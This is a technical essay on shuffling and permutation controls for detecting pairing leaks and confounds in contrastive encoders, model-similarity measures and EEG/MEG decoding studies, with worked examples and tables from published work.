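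Wrongly reporting a p-value as zero does the most harm when you test many models. A common correction multiplies each p-value by the number of tests, which leaves a zero unchanged. With the correct formula, 999 re-matchings can't give a p-value below 0.001, which becomes 0.1 after correcting for 100 models. You would need at least 1,999 re-matchings for any of those models to reach a corrected p-value of 0.05.

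The re-matched data must also go through the same selection as the true data. Studies that compare a vision model with a language model often score every layer of one against every layer of the other and report the highest score. Deeper models have more layer pairs, so their highest score is larger even when the models have nothing in common. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* and *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) both account for this by applying each re-matching to all the layers and taking the highest score again.

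The correction weakened one of the field's main findings, that more capable language models are more similar to vision models on centred kernel alignment (CKA). CKA measures how closely the similarities between items in one set of vectors match those in another. The correlation between capability and a linear version of CKA fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction, which also adjusted for the length of the vectors. The correlation between capability and a measure based on shared nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. The same precaution applies if you use the test pairs to choose a model's best checkpoint or layer.

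### 256 pairs from eight sources

If the same 256 pairs from 8 sources are now held-out data, a model that recognises only the source has to guess among that source's 32 answers for each pair. On average it gets 256/32, or 8, right, though anything from 5 to 11 would be unremarkable.

A global permutation re-matches answers across all the sources. Each answer is equally likely to go to any question, so each of the model's choices has a 1/256 chance of being correct, and the expected number of correct choices is 1. A random re-matching gives 8 or more correct choices only about once in 100,000 attempts. With 999 re-matchings, the p-value will almost certainly be 0.001, and the model passes the test.

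The test correctly detects that the questions and answers are related, since they share a source, but this doesn't show that the model understands them.

A within-source permutation gives each question an answer from its own source. The model's choice is then correct with probability 1/32, so the expected number of correct choices is 8, the same as the number on the true pairs. About 55% of re-matchings give at least 8 correct choices, so the p-value is about 0.55. This provides no evidence that the model uses any information beyond the source.

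Suppose, as in the earlier example, that each source covers the same 8 topics, with 4 pairs per topic. The table gives the expected number of correct choices.

| What the model recognises | True pairs | Permuted globally | Permuted within source | Permuted within source and topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source only | 8 | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Topic only | 8 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Source and topic | 64 | 1 | 8 | 64 |
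| A code unique to each pair | 256 | 1 | 8 | 64 |

The first two models have the same loss, the same number of correct choices and the same result under global permutation. Only the within-source permutation distinguishes them. Permuting within both source and topic then shows whether a model uses any information more specific than the topic.

Counting correct choices adds some noise, because the source-only model picks at random among tied answers. Using the loss avoids this noise. The model's loss is exactly 3.47 nats for every re-matching within sources, so every re-matching ties with the true pairs and the p-value is 1.

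### Choosing the groups

Within-group permutation rules out a cue only if everything in the group shares it. As with single-source batches, a file that mixes several websites can be too broad a group, and so can one patient's recordings from several sessions.

Smaller groups hold more cues constant but make the test less sensitive, because a random re-matching leaves one true pair per group on average. With 256 pairs in groups of 32, a perfect model drops from 256 correct choices to an average of 8, but with groups of two it drops only to 128. Very small datasets may also have too few re-matchings to give a low p-value. Three groups of two can be arranged in only eight ways, so the p-value cannot be below 1/8.

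Continuous recordings need a different kind of restriction. In *The Platonic Brain*, Waehner, Tagliazucchi and colleagues (2026) studied EEG recordings (electrical activity measured from the scalp) of six people watching the same 180 minutes of a television series. They divided the recordings into short windows and compared the vectors that different models produced for the same window.

Adjacent windows tend to have similar vectors in any model, because both brain activity and the scene on screen usually change gradually. Two models can therefore both give neighbouring windows similar vectors without having anything else in common. A free shuffle removes this shared pattern, so the true matching beats it too easily. Waehner and colleagues instead shifted one sequence against the other, moving windows that ran past the end to the beginning. This breaks the match between the sequences but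 keeps each one's order, apart from the point where the end meets the beginning. With 1,080 windows there are only 1,079 shifts, so they could try them all, and the smallest possible p-value was 1/1,080.

EEG models of different types still resembled one another more than the shifted versions did. The difference was significant at the 5% level in all 78 nearest-neighbour comparisons and in 75 of the 78 CKA comparisons. As one family of EEG models grew larger, its nearest neighbours agreed more with those of a vision model, but the agreement under shifting rose at a similar rate. Most of the increase therefore came from the gradual changes over time and is not evidence that larger models capture more of what is on screen.

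### Re-matching with similar items

When a dataset has no ready-made groups, captions can be swapped between similar images. Weng, Martin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alignment under Hard Negative Re-Pairing*, using a separate language model to judge which captions were alike. Each caption still went to exactly one image, and no image kept its own. About nine in ten of the new captions came from an image that shared a category of object with the image receiving the caption, compared with about one in three under random re-matching. Two people checked a sample, and both judged the new caption wrong in an estimated 61% of cases.

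How much this mattered depended on the measure. For a vision model and a language model trained separately, CKA was 0.66 when every caption was replaced with a similar one, but only 0.46 when 80% of the images kept their own captions and the rest received random ones. This is partly because CKA is computed over pairs of images. With 80% of captions kept, both images have their own captions in only about 64% of pairs.

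Weng and colleagues also tested 22 models that match images with captions. They measured how much of each score's advantage over random re-matching remained when similar captions replaced the correct ones. Agreement between nearest neighbours kept about three quarters of its advantage. The share of searches that ranked the assigned partner in the top ten kept about half, and the share that ranked it first kept about a tenth. One model ranked the correct caption first for 47% of images but the substitute first for only 4%.

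Some of that drop is unavoidable, because the rankings stayed fixed and only one caption can rank first. If the original caption ranks first for 47% of images, the substitute can rank first for at most 53%. But the substitute ranked first for fewer than 8% of the images whose original caption did not, so the model usually does distinguish between similar captions.

A within-group permutation may therefore barely change CKA even when the model matches individual items well, and you could wrongly conclude that the group explains everything. The contrastive loss and the share of correct first choices are safer scores, because both depend on telling an item's partner apart from its closest competitors. Weng and colleagues' method does not itself give a p-value, since it produces one chosen matching instead of a random sample of matchings.

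### Training and testing on random matches

Permuting vectors after a trained model has computed them can't detect a leak in how they were computed. For example, the joint encoder gives both items in a pair the average of their two vectors. If each question is encoded with its own answer, the encoder makes all 256 choices correctly. Re-matching the vectors afterwards reduces this to about 1 correct choice, so the model passes even the within-source test.

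The solution is to re-match the items before encoding them:

1. Match each training question with a random answer, and treat that answer as its true partner throughout training.
2. Train as usual, with the same batches, normalisation and joint encoding.
3. Take questions and answers that the model has never seen, and match them at random too.
4. Encode these new pairs in the same way, and count how often the model picks the assigned partner.

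Re-matching the pairs should leave no relation between partners to learn. If the model still beats chance on new pairs, either the procedure must reveal which items belong together or the re-matching must have preserved a cue. The test needs new items because a large model can memorise random training pairs. With 256 candidates, chance gives one correct choice on average, and four or more about 2% of the time.

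The table gives the expected number of correct choices for four encoders. The normalisation group has 32 pairs, as in the momentum contrast example, but the negatives here come from the same batch.

| Encoder | True pairs | Vectors re-matched after encoding | Items re-matched before encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, matches content perfectly | 256 | 1 | 1 |
| Independent, recognises only the source | 8 | 1 | 1 |
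| Recognises only the normalisation group | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| Joint, averages its two inputs | 256 | 1 | 256 |

Only the last column separates leaks in the computation from information in the data. The averaging encoder matches random pairs perfectly because it processes each item in the same pass as its assigned partner. Under randomised pairing, where the other item in the pass is chosen independently of the target, the encoder's score would drop to about 1.

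You can also run steps 3 and 4 on a model trained on true pairs, which shows whether that model responds to a shared pass or group. Retraining on random pairs is a stronger test of the procedure, because a model trained on true pairs may ignore a leak and match the content instead. With random pairs there is no content to match, so the model can improve on new pairs only by using the leak.

A useful experiment for Lunder's Tree Matching model would be to send randomly matched questions and answers through together, train the model to match them, and see whether it can match new random pairs. It needs only the pretraining stage and no labels. The decoy data described earlier for T-cell receptors follow the same logic.

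If you re-match training items within sources instead, a model can still learn to recognise the source. It should make 8 correct choices on new pairs re-matched in the same way, which measures how much the source alone contributes. Comparing this model with one trained on true pairs shows what the finer relation adds to performance on later tasks.

### A joint encoder that never saw exact pairs

In *Relaxing Cross-Modal Correspondence for Multimodal Remote Sensing Pretraining*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a joint encoder on photographs paired with depth maps, which estimate how far away each part of a scene is. A separate network had computed each map from its photograph. In one version of the training, every photograph came with its own map. In another, it came with the map of a different photograph of the same class, such as another airliner. The encoder learned to name the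 class, so its loss was not contrastive.

They then used each photograph's vector to search for its own depth map among 5,817 held-out maps. The encoder trained on exact pairs ranked the right map first 97.89% of the time, and the one trained without any exact pairs did so 97.59% of the time. Chance is about 0.02%.

This is surprisingly good for an encoder that was not trained on the task. It may have matched outlines in the photograph to those in the depth map. But Ma and colleagues computed the vectors by passing each photograph through the encoder together with its own map, and the two exchange information inside it. They therefore describe the result as a property of the joint representation, not of separate encoders.

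Encoding each photograph in the same pass as a different photograph's map would help separate the two explanations. If the photograph's vector then matched the map from that pass, the match would come from the shared computation. If it still matched its own map, the encoder would have to be using the content.

### Raising the share of re-matched pairs in steps

Comparing only 0% and 100% exact pairs can miss effects at intermediate proportions. Ma and colleagues also trained encoders with 25%, 50% and 75% exact pairs, reselecting the photographs that kept their own maps in each pass through the data. They then froze each encoder and trained a small network on top of it to label land cover in aerial images. The table shows the overlap between predicted and actual areas, averaged over classes, for two cities.

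| Share of exact pairs | Potsdam | Vaihingen |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.06% | 70.61% |
| 25% | 77.10% | 70.76% |
| 50% | 77.22% | 71.53% |
| 75% | 76.94% | 69.92% |
| 100% | 76.93% | 70.16% |

Exact pairs made almost no difference in Potsdam. The Vaihingen scores varied more but showed no steady trend. Ma and colleagues ran each version twice and reported the better run, so the peak at 50% could easily be luck. Exact pairs did raise accuracy on the training task, classifying photographs, from 79.25% to 81.80%. The Potsdam and Vaihingen results suggest that the class supplied most of what was useful for mapping land cover. A contrastive model might respond differently, because its loss rewards finding the exact partner.

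Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, tried much smaller shares of true pairs. They trained a sparse autoencoder for each of several vision models, using the vectors the model produced for ImageNet photographs. A sparse autoencoder is a network that describes a vector as a combination of a few "concepts", and they wanted each concept to mean the same thing in every model. For a set share of the data, they trained on different models' vectors for the same photograph. For the rest, they only made the overall distributions of vectors and concepts similar, without pairing individual photographs.

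The table gives two scores. Translation measures how well concepts from one model can reproduce another model's vectors, and consistency measures how well the concepts themselves correspond.

| Share of matched pairs | Translation | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.733 | 0.619 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.729 | 0.813 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.732 | 0.795 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.602 | 0.544 |
| None | 0.143 | 0.000 |

One matched pair in a hundred was enough for good scores. With no matched pairs, consistency fell to zero and translation fell to about 0.137, the score for autoencoders trained with no attempt at alignment. The condition with no matched pairs works much like a leakage test, since it shows that the procedure doesn't produce the correspondence without them.

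The higher consistency with fewer pairs could come from the added training on overall distributions, which the fully matched version lacked. The unmatched photographs also had no partners, whereas a permuted pair trains the model on a false match. Permuting 99% of the pairs could therefore do much more damage than leaving them unmatched.

Still, the scores show that results need not fall in proportion to the number of true pairs. A researcher who stopped at 25% true pairs might find no decline and wrongly conclude that true pairs were unnecessary. A graded control should include a version with no pairing information, and preferably several with very little.

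### Testing whether the list of pairs leaks information

The way a dataset pairs its sentences can give away information about its labels. This concern applies to *Trans-Encoder* (Liu, Jiao and colleagues, 2021), which trains on a task's sentence pairs without using their labels. An independent encoder first scores the similarity of each pair, and a joint encoder learns to reproduce those scores. The joint encoder then produces new scores to train the independent one, and the cycle repeats. If the dataset's pairs tend to be more similar than random ones, the method might benefit from the pairing itself.

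Their control kept only the list. They treated every listed pair as a positive and trained an independent encoder with the ordinary contrastive loss. An improvement would mean that the list alone was useful. The table gives results for one starting model, multiplied by 100. The first row shows the correlation between the model's ranking and human ratings, and the other rows show AUC.

| Task | Starting model | All listed pairs as positives | Trans-Encoder, joint version |
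|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence similarity | 76.10 | 73.93 | 78.86 |
| Duplicate questions | 81.82 | 74.00 | 85.16 |
| Questions and answers | 73.54 | 77.56 | 80.49 |
| Paraphrases | 75.06 | 75.25 | 76.09 |
| Average | 76.63 | 75.19 | 80.15 |

The list alone lowered the average, while the full method raised it. With a second starting model, the control lowered the average from 77.00 to 74.71, and the full method raised it to 82.27. The method is therefore unlikely to have worked because listed pairs tend to be similar in general. That tendency shouldn't help much anyway, because the tests rank the listed pairs against one another, and raising all their scores equally doesn't change the ranking.

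However, the lists could contain useful information that this control's training method fails to extract. They include many pairs that are not similar, and treating those as positives trains the encoder to ignore real differences.

Questions and answers were the clearest exception, with a gain of about 4 points. Liu and colleagues suspect the encoder simply benefited from practice on the right kind of sentence. They could check this by training on the same sentences without the list, using two slightly different encodings of each sentence as the positive pair. If the gain remained, the list wouldn't be needed to explain it.

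### Which control detects which cue

Some cues need a different kind of re-matching. If generated negatives have a recognisable style, for example, you can swap the right answers between questions and leave each question's generated negatives in place. A model that relies on the style will pick the swapped-in answer as often as it picked the right one before.

Re-matching pairs cannot isolate the effect of a code that is unique to each pair, like the numbers that Bleeker and colleagues added to images and captions. Shuffling only among pairs that share a code would leave one pair in each group, with nothing to exchange. Isolating the effect requires removing the code, or swapping it between items while leaving their content in place.

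| Pairing cue | Control that can detect it | Sign that the model uses the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics of a normalisation group | Random matches, made before the batch is split into groups | It matches new random pairs better than chance |
| A shared pass through a joint encoder | Random matches, with assigned partners encoded together | It matches new random pairs better than chance |
| Format of a website or dataset | Permutation within each website or dataset | It beats global permutation but not permutation within the source |
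| A speaker's voice or a patient's anatomy | Permutation within each speaker or patient | It beats global permutation but not permutation within the person |
| Microphone, room or electrode placement | Permutation within each session | It beats permutation within the person but not within the session |
| Gradual change during a recording | Shifting one whole sequence against the other | It beats a free shuffle but not the shifts |
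| Colours or camera settings | Permutation among images with similar colours or settings | Its advantage over re-matched pairs shrinks or disappears |
| A mark found only on negatives | A one-input baseline, then exchanging the right answers while the negatives stay in place | It still picks the real answers after the exchange |
| A code unique to each pair | Removing the code, or swapping it between items | Its choices follow the code, or its accuracy collapses without it |

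## When shuffling controls mislead

A researcher can run any of these controls correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion. The model may have memorised the shuffled pairs, or the shuffle may have been so broad that a model relying on a cue would pass. A score can look impressive because nobody measured what a model could achieve without the data of interest. A shuffle can also make the task harder as well as removing the cue.

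### Memorised pairs

Random matches leave a model no relation to learn, but it can still lower its training loss by memorizing the pairs. A falling training loss therefore doesn't prove that something reveals the partners. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained standard image networks, with the usual settings, on CIFAR-10 photographs with random labels. One network learned 100% of the training labels but scored 9.78% on new photographs, where guessing among the ten categories gives 10%. On ImageNet, a network learned 95.20% of more than a million random labels. Networks could also learn labels for images of pure noise.

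Comparing how well two models fit random pairs isn't a reliable test of leakage. A model may fit shuffled pairs better simply because its training constrains it less. AlexNet, for example, fitted random labels easily but failed when training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Training error is low with both true and random labels, and only the error on new data differs (*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, 2026).

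Zhang and colleagues explain that a network begins to fit random labels after several passes through the data, because the labels stay the same each time. An alternative to testing on new pairs is therefore to draw a new random matching for every pass. A partner memorised in one pass is then usually wrong in the next, but a leak through joint encoding or a normalisation group still reveals the correct partner. If you record the loss on each batch before the model learns from it, the average can fall below ln N only if something reveals the partners.

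Performance on later tasks is a poor test of whether shuffling removed all information about the true pairs. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) found that training on random labels sometimes improves a network's performance on later tasks and sometimes harms it. The network still learns about the images themselves, so a model trained on shuffled pairs could outperform an untrained one even if no pairing information survived the shuffle.

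Mismatched pairs also occur in ordinary training data, where researchers call them noisy correspondence. *BiCro* (2023) estimates that they make up 3% to 20% of Conceptual Captions, a large collection of images and captions from the web. Researchers have developed training methods for such data since work by Huang and colleagues in 2021. To test its method, *PCSR* (2025) randomly mismatched between 20% and 80% of the pairs in Flickr30K and MS-COCO. In one comparison with 80% mismatched, the method ranked the right caption first for 63.1% of images and the right image first for 44.6% of captions, compared with 58.7% and 40.8% for the strongest earlier method.

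Retrieval can work with so few true pairs because random mismatches don't change the order of the ideal scores. Let $r$ be the ratio $p(y|x)/p(y)$ for true pairs. If a share $m$ of the training pairs are random mismatches, the ratio in the training data is

$$r' = (1-m)\,r + m$$

Suppose that 5% of all captions mention a dog, but every true caption of a dog photograph does. The ratio is 20 with true pairs and 4.8 when 80% of the pairs are mismatched, which is still far above 1. Since $r'$ rises with $r$ for any $m$ below 1, an ideal encoder would rank the candidates in the same order as it would with true pairs.

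The formula applies equally to pairing cues. Shuffling 80% of the pairs weakens but doesn't remove the link between a question's format and its answer's format. Good results after a partial shuffle are therefore not evidence of a leak in the procedure.

Real encoders learn from limited data, and mismatched pairs harm them. *PC²* (2024) describes the damage as profound when such pairs stay in training, and most methods in this field try to identify these pairs and either correct or discount them. The 63.1% partly reflects how well PCSR does this.

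### Recordings grouped by class

A shuffle that is too broad can fail to reveal a cue, as a dispute about EEG showed. Spampinato and colleagues recorded EEG from six people looking at 50 photographs from each of 40 classes, and reported that a network could identify the class from the EEG 82.9% of the time. They showed all the photographs of a class in a row. EEG signals drift slowly, so recordings made close together tend to be alike, and the time of recording identified the class.

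Li, Johansen and colleagues (2018), in *Training on the test set?*, reanalysed these data and made new recordings of one person, some in blocks of a single class and others with the classes in mixed order. They also gave every trial in a mixed-order block the same arbitrary label, regardless of what the photograph showed. The table gives results for two of their classifiers, using unfiltered data for the new recordings. Chance accuracy is 2.5%.

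| Recordings | Labels | Tested on | Linear classifier | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, one class per block | True | Other trials | 94.0% | 97.4% |
| Original, one class per block | True | A person left out of training | 3.4% | 3.1% |
| New, one class per block | True | Other trials | 100.0% | 85.9% |
| New, mixed order | True | Other trials | 2.7% | 2.1% |
| New, mixed order | One arbitrary label per block | Other trials | 100.0% | 95.4% |

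Mixing the order reduced accuracy to chance. The last row shows that accuracy was high in the other designs because the classifiers could identify the block almost perfectly, even when its label had nothing to do with the photographs. In the original data, Spampinato and colleagues' network reached 92.9% accuracy from a single random millisecond of each recording, which would be surprising if the network were following the brain's response to an image.

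A global permutation wouldn't have detected this, just as it didn't detect the model that recognised only the source. Recordings and labels are related because both depend on the time of recording, so the true labels would easily outperform shuffled ones.

No other shuffle of the block recordings would show whether the classifier used the photographs or the time. Shuffling labels within a block changes nothing, because all the labels in a block are the same. Swapping the labels of whole blocks and retraining only renames the classes, so accuracy would stay high in either case. Telling the two apart requires data in which one block contains several classes, or one class appears in several blocks.

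These models were classifiers, but a contrastive model that matches EEG to photographs could use the same cue. In a large batch drawn equally from 40 classes, recognising the block would lower the loss by up to ln 40, or 3.69 nats.

Spampinato's group disputes how much this affected their data. In *Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification* (2020), Palazzo, Spampinato and colleagues agree that slow drift had inflated the original result, but they still reached about 50% accuracy after filtering it out. They also tried to identify the neighbouring block from EEG recorded while the screen was blank, and did only slightly better than chance.

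The blank-screen result is good evidence that their recordings drifted less than those of Li and colleagues. The 50% result is weaker evidence that the classifier used the photographs, because filtering may not remove every sign of time. In the mixed-order recordings of Li and colleagues, the convolutional network still identified the arbitrary block labels 47.7% of the time after filtering.

The same problem recurs in newer work. Adeika and Osuagwu (2026), in *How large an effect would we have seen?*, studied a public dataset in which ten people say, imagine saying or visualise four Spanish words. In all 30 sessions, the imagined-speech trials came before the visualisation trials, so trial number alone separates them perfectly. Their decoder had distinguished the two with 86% accuracy before they noticed this.

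They then compared only the last trials of one block with the first trials of the next. But a decoder could also distinguish trials before and after a break when the task stayed the same, with up to 63% accuracy (chance is 50%), so even a short pause evidently changes the recording.

A model's errors can also hint at a time cue. *Handwriting decoding as a challenging motor task for EEG Foundation Models* (2026) describes a dataset in which decoders mostly confused letters next to each other in the alphabet, such as f and g. This would make sense if the participants had written the letters in alphabetical order.

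A narrower shuffle can change the conclusion drawn from a control, as in *CIPHER* (2026). One of its EEG decoders identified how a speech sound is produced with 82.2% accuracy. That was not significantly higher than the 80.6% average accuracy with labels shuffled only within blocks of the experiment (p = 0.53).

### Scores that noise can match

A brain decoder's accuracy means little unless we know how well the same system does without brain data. In *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?*, Jo, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested this for systems that turn EEG into sentences. They used recordings of people reading and replaced the EEG with random numbers in training, testing or both.

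Earlier studies had tested models with teacher forcing, which supplies the correct previous words as the model generates each new one. The table gives BLEU-1 scores, roughly the percentage of generated words that occur in the true sentence.

| Language model | Correct previous words supplied | EEG in training and testing | Noise in training and testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | Yes | 39.3 | 39.7 |
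| Pegasus | Yes | 38.2 | 39.2 |
| T5 | Yes | 43.5 | 43.6 |
| BART | No | 13.7 | 14.2 |
| Pegasus | No | 8.5 | 9.1 |
| T5 | No | 16.6 | 15.5 |

Noise did as well as EEG or slightly better, except when T5 had to write without being given the correct words. In that case EEG scored about one point higher, but only half a point higher on another set of reading tasks. Without the correct words, the models often began with "He was", whatever the person had been reading.

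A permuted-pair control could have missed this. With teacher forcing, the model receives the words of the true sentence, so the sentence it generates reflects them. Randomly re-matching the finished sentences with the originals would therefore make the fit much worse, and the system would pass the control. Swapping the EEG recordings before decoding, while leaving the supplied words in place, would have exposed the problem.

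A follow-up, *Evaluating EEG-to-text models through noise-based performance analysis* (2025), again found that many models do at least as well on noise as on EEG. In *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) argue that these failures don't settle whether EEG contains readable language, because existing benchmarks neglect how unstable EEG is. They recorded a new dataset to address this. The noise results do leave the question open, since they concern particular models and recordings.

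Some recent retrieval studies use shuffled pairs as a control. *Brain-to-Image Generation* (2026) matched one person's EEG to 200 images and ranked the right image first 13.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% after the pairs were randomly shuffled. *BrainBind* (2026) found that brain-to-video retrieval stayed near chance with shuffled video features and with random brain data. These results suggest that the scoring is sound, but shuffling across all pairs can't show whether the 13.5% comes from a pairing shortcut.

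Random brain data can reveal more if they go through the same processing and training as real recordings. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal shortcuts confound non-invasive auditory language decoding and motivate shortcut-free evaluation*, tested random data on models that use EEG or MEG, which measures the brain's magnetic field, to identify which of 50 words a person is hearing. The right word was among the models' top ten choices 63.7% of the time with brain recordings and 63.2% with random data.

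The cue was the duration of each word. The models received a series of three-second windows, each starting half a second before a word. Neighbouring windows overlapped more when the next word came sooner. Models given only the word's duration scored 60.9%, while those given a constant input scored 21.6%, close to the 20% expected from guessing.

The noise baseline exposed the cue because the researchers replaced the whole recording with noise before cutting it into windows, so neighboring windows contained the same noise where they overlapped. If they had generated new noise for each window, the windows would have had no noise in common, and the baseline would probably have dropped to chance without exposing the cue.

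Sentence length can also serve as a cue. In *What Are We Actually Decoding?* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a model predicted the next piece of text from MEG. It was right 90.6% of the time with MEG and 66.3% with noise. When all inputs had the same length, these figures fell to 5.10% and 1.53%.

The same paper has more encouraging results for contrastive training. With windows of equal length, and no overlap between the speech used in training and testing, an encoder matched MEG to the right stretch of audio 44.4% of the time. Guessing among the 1,464 candidates would succeed 0.07% of the time. The encoder processed each window separately, so it couldn't measure the overlap between neighbours.

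Combining the scores of windows from the same sentence raised this to 52.1%. Without a correction for the number of candidates per sentence, the method favoured long sentences, which raised the figure to 71.2% and made it the least trustworthy result.

### Similarity between models

Similarity scores need a baseline too, because two unrelated sets of vectors can appear similar. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* shows that this happens to CKA when the vectors are long and the items few. For random vectors with $d$ independent numbers each and $n$ items, linear CKA is on average about

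$$\frac{d/n}{1 + d/n}$$

With 1,024 items, that is 0.11 for vectors of 128 numbers and 0.50 for vectors of 1,024. Larger models usually have longer vectors, so their scores can rise even if they have nothing more in common. The share of nearest neighbours that two unrelated models agree on doesn't depend on vector length. With ten neighbours and 1,024 items, it is about 1%.

The correction sets a threshold $\tau$ that only about 5% of randomly re-matched scores exceed. A score $s$ then becomes

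$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\!\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\; 0\right)$$

If $\tau$ is 0.5, a score of 0.6 becomes 0.2, and anything up to 0.5 becomes zero.

The correction described earlier weakened the link between a language model's capability and its CKA with vision models, but not the link between capability and agreement on nearest neighbours. Other measures of overall geometry behaved like CKA, and a comparison of video and language models showed the same pattern. These results therefore support only part of Huh and colleagues' 2024 proposal that models become more alike as they grow, because the models match in which items are close together but not in how close they are.

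This correction uses a global permutation, so it has the weakness seen in the EEG case. The paper notes that grouped data need restricted permutations. The neighbours that remain after the correction could partly reflect broad topics. Permuting images and texts only within each topic would show whether the models also agree on finer distinctions.

### Shuffles that change the task

Accuracy can drop after shuffling for reasons other than the loss of a cue. To disrupt the word-length cue, Zhang and colleagues moved the start of every window by a random amount, up to two seconds in either direction. Accuracy fell markedly for noise, which can only be because the cue was weaker. It also fell for brain recordings, but there the shift did more than weaken the cue, because about 37.5% of the windows would start after the word had begun and miss part of the brain's response to it.

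Shifting all the windows of a sentence by the same random amount would separate these effects. The windows would be as badly aligned with the words as they are with independent shifts, but their overlaps would still reveal word length. If accuracy fell just as far, poor alignment would be enough to explain the drop.

Grouping the words in fifties instead of by sentence also removed a cue from the number of words in a sentence. Accuracy with brain recordings fell from 28.2% to 15.2%. This drop too could have more than one cause, since the model now had to process words from several sentences together.

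Comparing brain recordings with noise under the same conditions avoids much of this difficulty. When Zhang and colleagues removed all the timing cues, they may have made the task harder, but they did so for both inputs. The recordings kept a small advantage over noise in identifying words in one of three datasets and had little or none in the other two.

Palazzo and colleagues similarly object to mixing the order of photographs, arguing that people respond more consistently when images of one class appear together. They also point out that Li and colleagues' sessions lasted over 23 minutes, compared with about 4 minutes in the original experiment, and apparently had no breaks. Inattentive viewers might respond little to the photographs, leaving mostly drift for a classifier to use.

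This criticism is fair, since the new design changed more than the order. But Palazzo and colleagues' own mixed-order session, which lasted about 11.5 minutes, also gave chance accuracy on the true labels. Testing on a new person, as Li and colleagues did, removes the time cue but requires the classifier to work on a different brain. A cleaner design would show each class in several short blocks, spread over the session, and test on blocks left out of training. This would keep the advantages of grouping while making the time of recording much less useful for predicting the class.

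Shuffles in contrastive training can be just as ambiguous. The single-source batches in Arctic-Embed also made the negatives harder. Lunder's randomised pairing left his joint encoder few true pairs to compare, and he did not train a version without it.

### Conditions for a sound control

Testing on held-out items guards against memorisation only if the stimuli themselves are new, not just the recordings. In *The Repeated-Stimulus Confound in Electroencephalography* (2025), every model had a higher average accuracy when the same stimuli appeared in training and testing. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments on whole sentences, noise gave a lower error rate (0.244) than brain recordings (0.362) when the test used new people but familiar sentences. A model could recognise a familiar sentence by its length. With new sentences, error rates were high for both inputs.

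The shuffle also needs to be repeated, because with only one re-matching the p-value can't be lower than 1/2. *Brain-to-Image Generation* notes that its single shuffle is not a permutation test. Repeated shuffles also show what score to expect by chance, which may not be zero. *Cross-Subject Modeling for Widefield Calcium Imaging via Atlas-Aligned Spatiotemporal Tokenization* (2026) predicted animals' behaviour from brain activity and shuffled the behaviour within each session 1,000 times. In one dataset the shuffled scores stayed well above zero, because every trial followed the same timetable.

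The groups for a restricted shuffle should come from how the researchers collected the data, because file names and labels can be misleading. For months, Adeika and Osuagwu thought the code for spoken words meant imagined ones. Each label is worth tabulating against the person, the session and the position in the session before training, because if a label never varies within a group, only new data will help.

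A control that shows no effect is informative only if it could have detected one. Adeika and Osuagwu tested whether their decoders could detect an effect of known size by adding one to real EEG. They weakened each participant's natural brain rhythm in a different pattern for each of four words. The table shows how often two decoders identified the correct word, compared with 25% for guessing.

| Planted effect, in millionths of a volt | Simple classifier, same person | EEGNet, same person | EEGNet, new person |
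|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6% | 24.3% | 24.4% |
| 0.54 | 57.8% | 24.8% | 25.3% |
| 1.08 | 81.7% | 25.7% | 30.4% |
| 2.16 | 93.0% | 25.8% | 66.2% |
| 4.31 | 98.1% | 28.8% | 77.2% |

EEGNet, a popular neural network, barely detected an effect within one person that the simple classifier detected almost every time. A study that used only EEGNet could have found nothing and wrongly concluded that there was nothing in the recordings to find.

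The same method works for leaks in contrastive training. For a joint encoder, you could pair items at random, then process a small share of the assigned pairs together and everything else in separate random combinations. Suppose the share is 3% and the test has 256 new pairs. An encoder that has learned to pick whichever item was processed in the same pass would make about 8 correct choices, compared with 1 by chance. Counting four or more correct choices as a detection would catch this leak about 95% of the time and raise a false alarm about 2% of the time. If the trained encoder scores at chance, the control can't detect a leak of that size, so a clean result on the real procedure doesn't rule one out.
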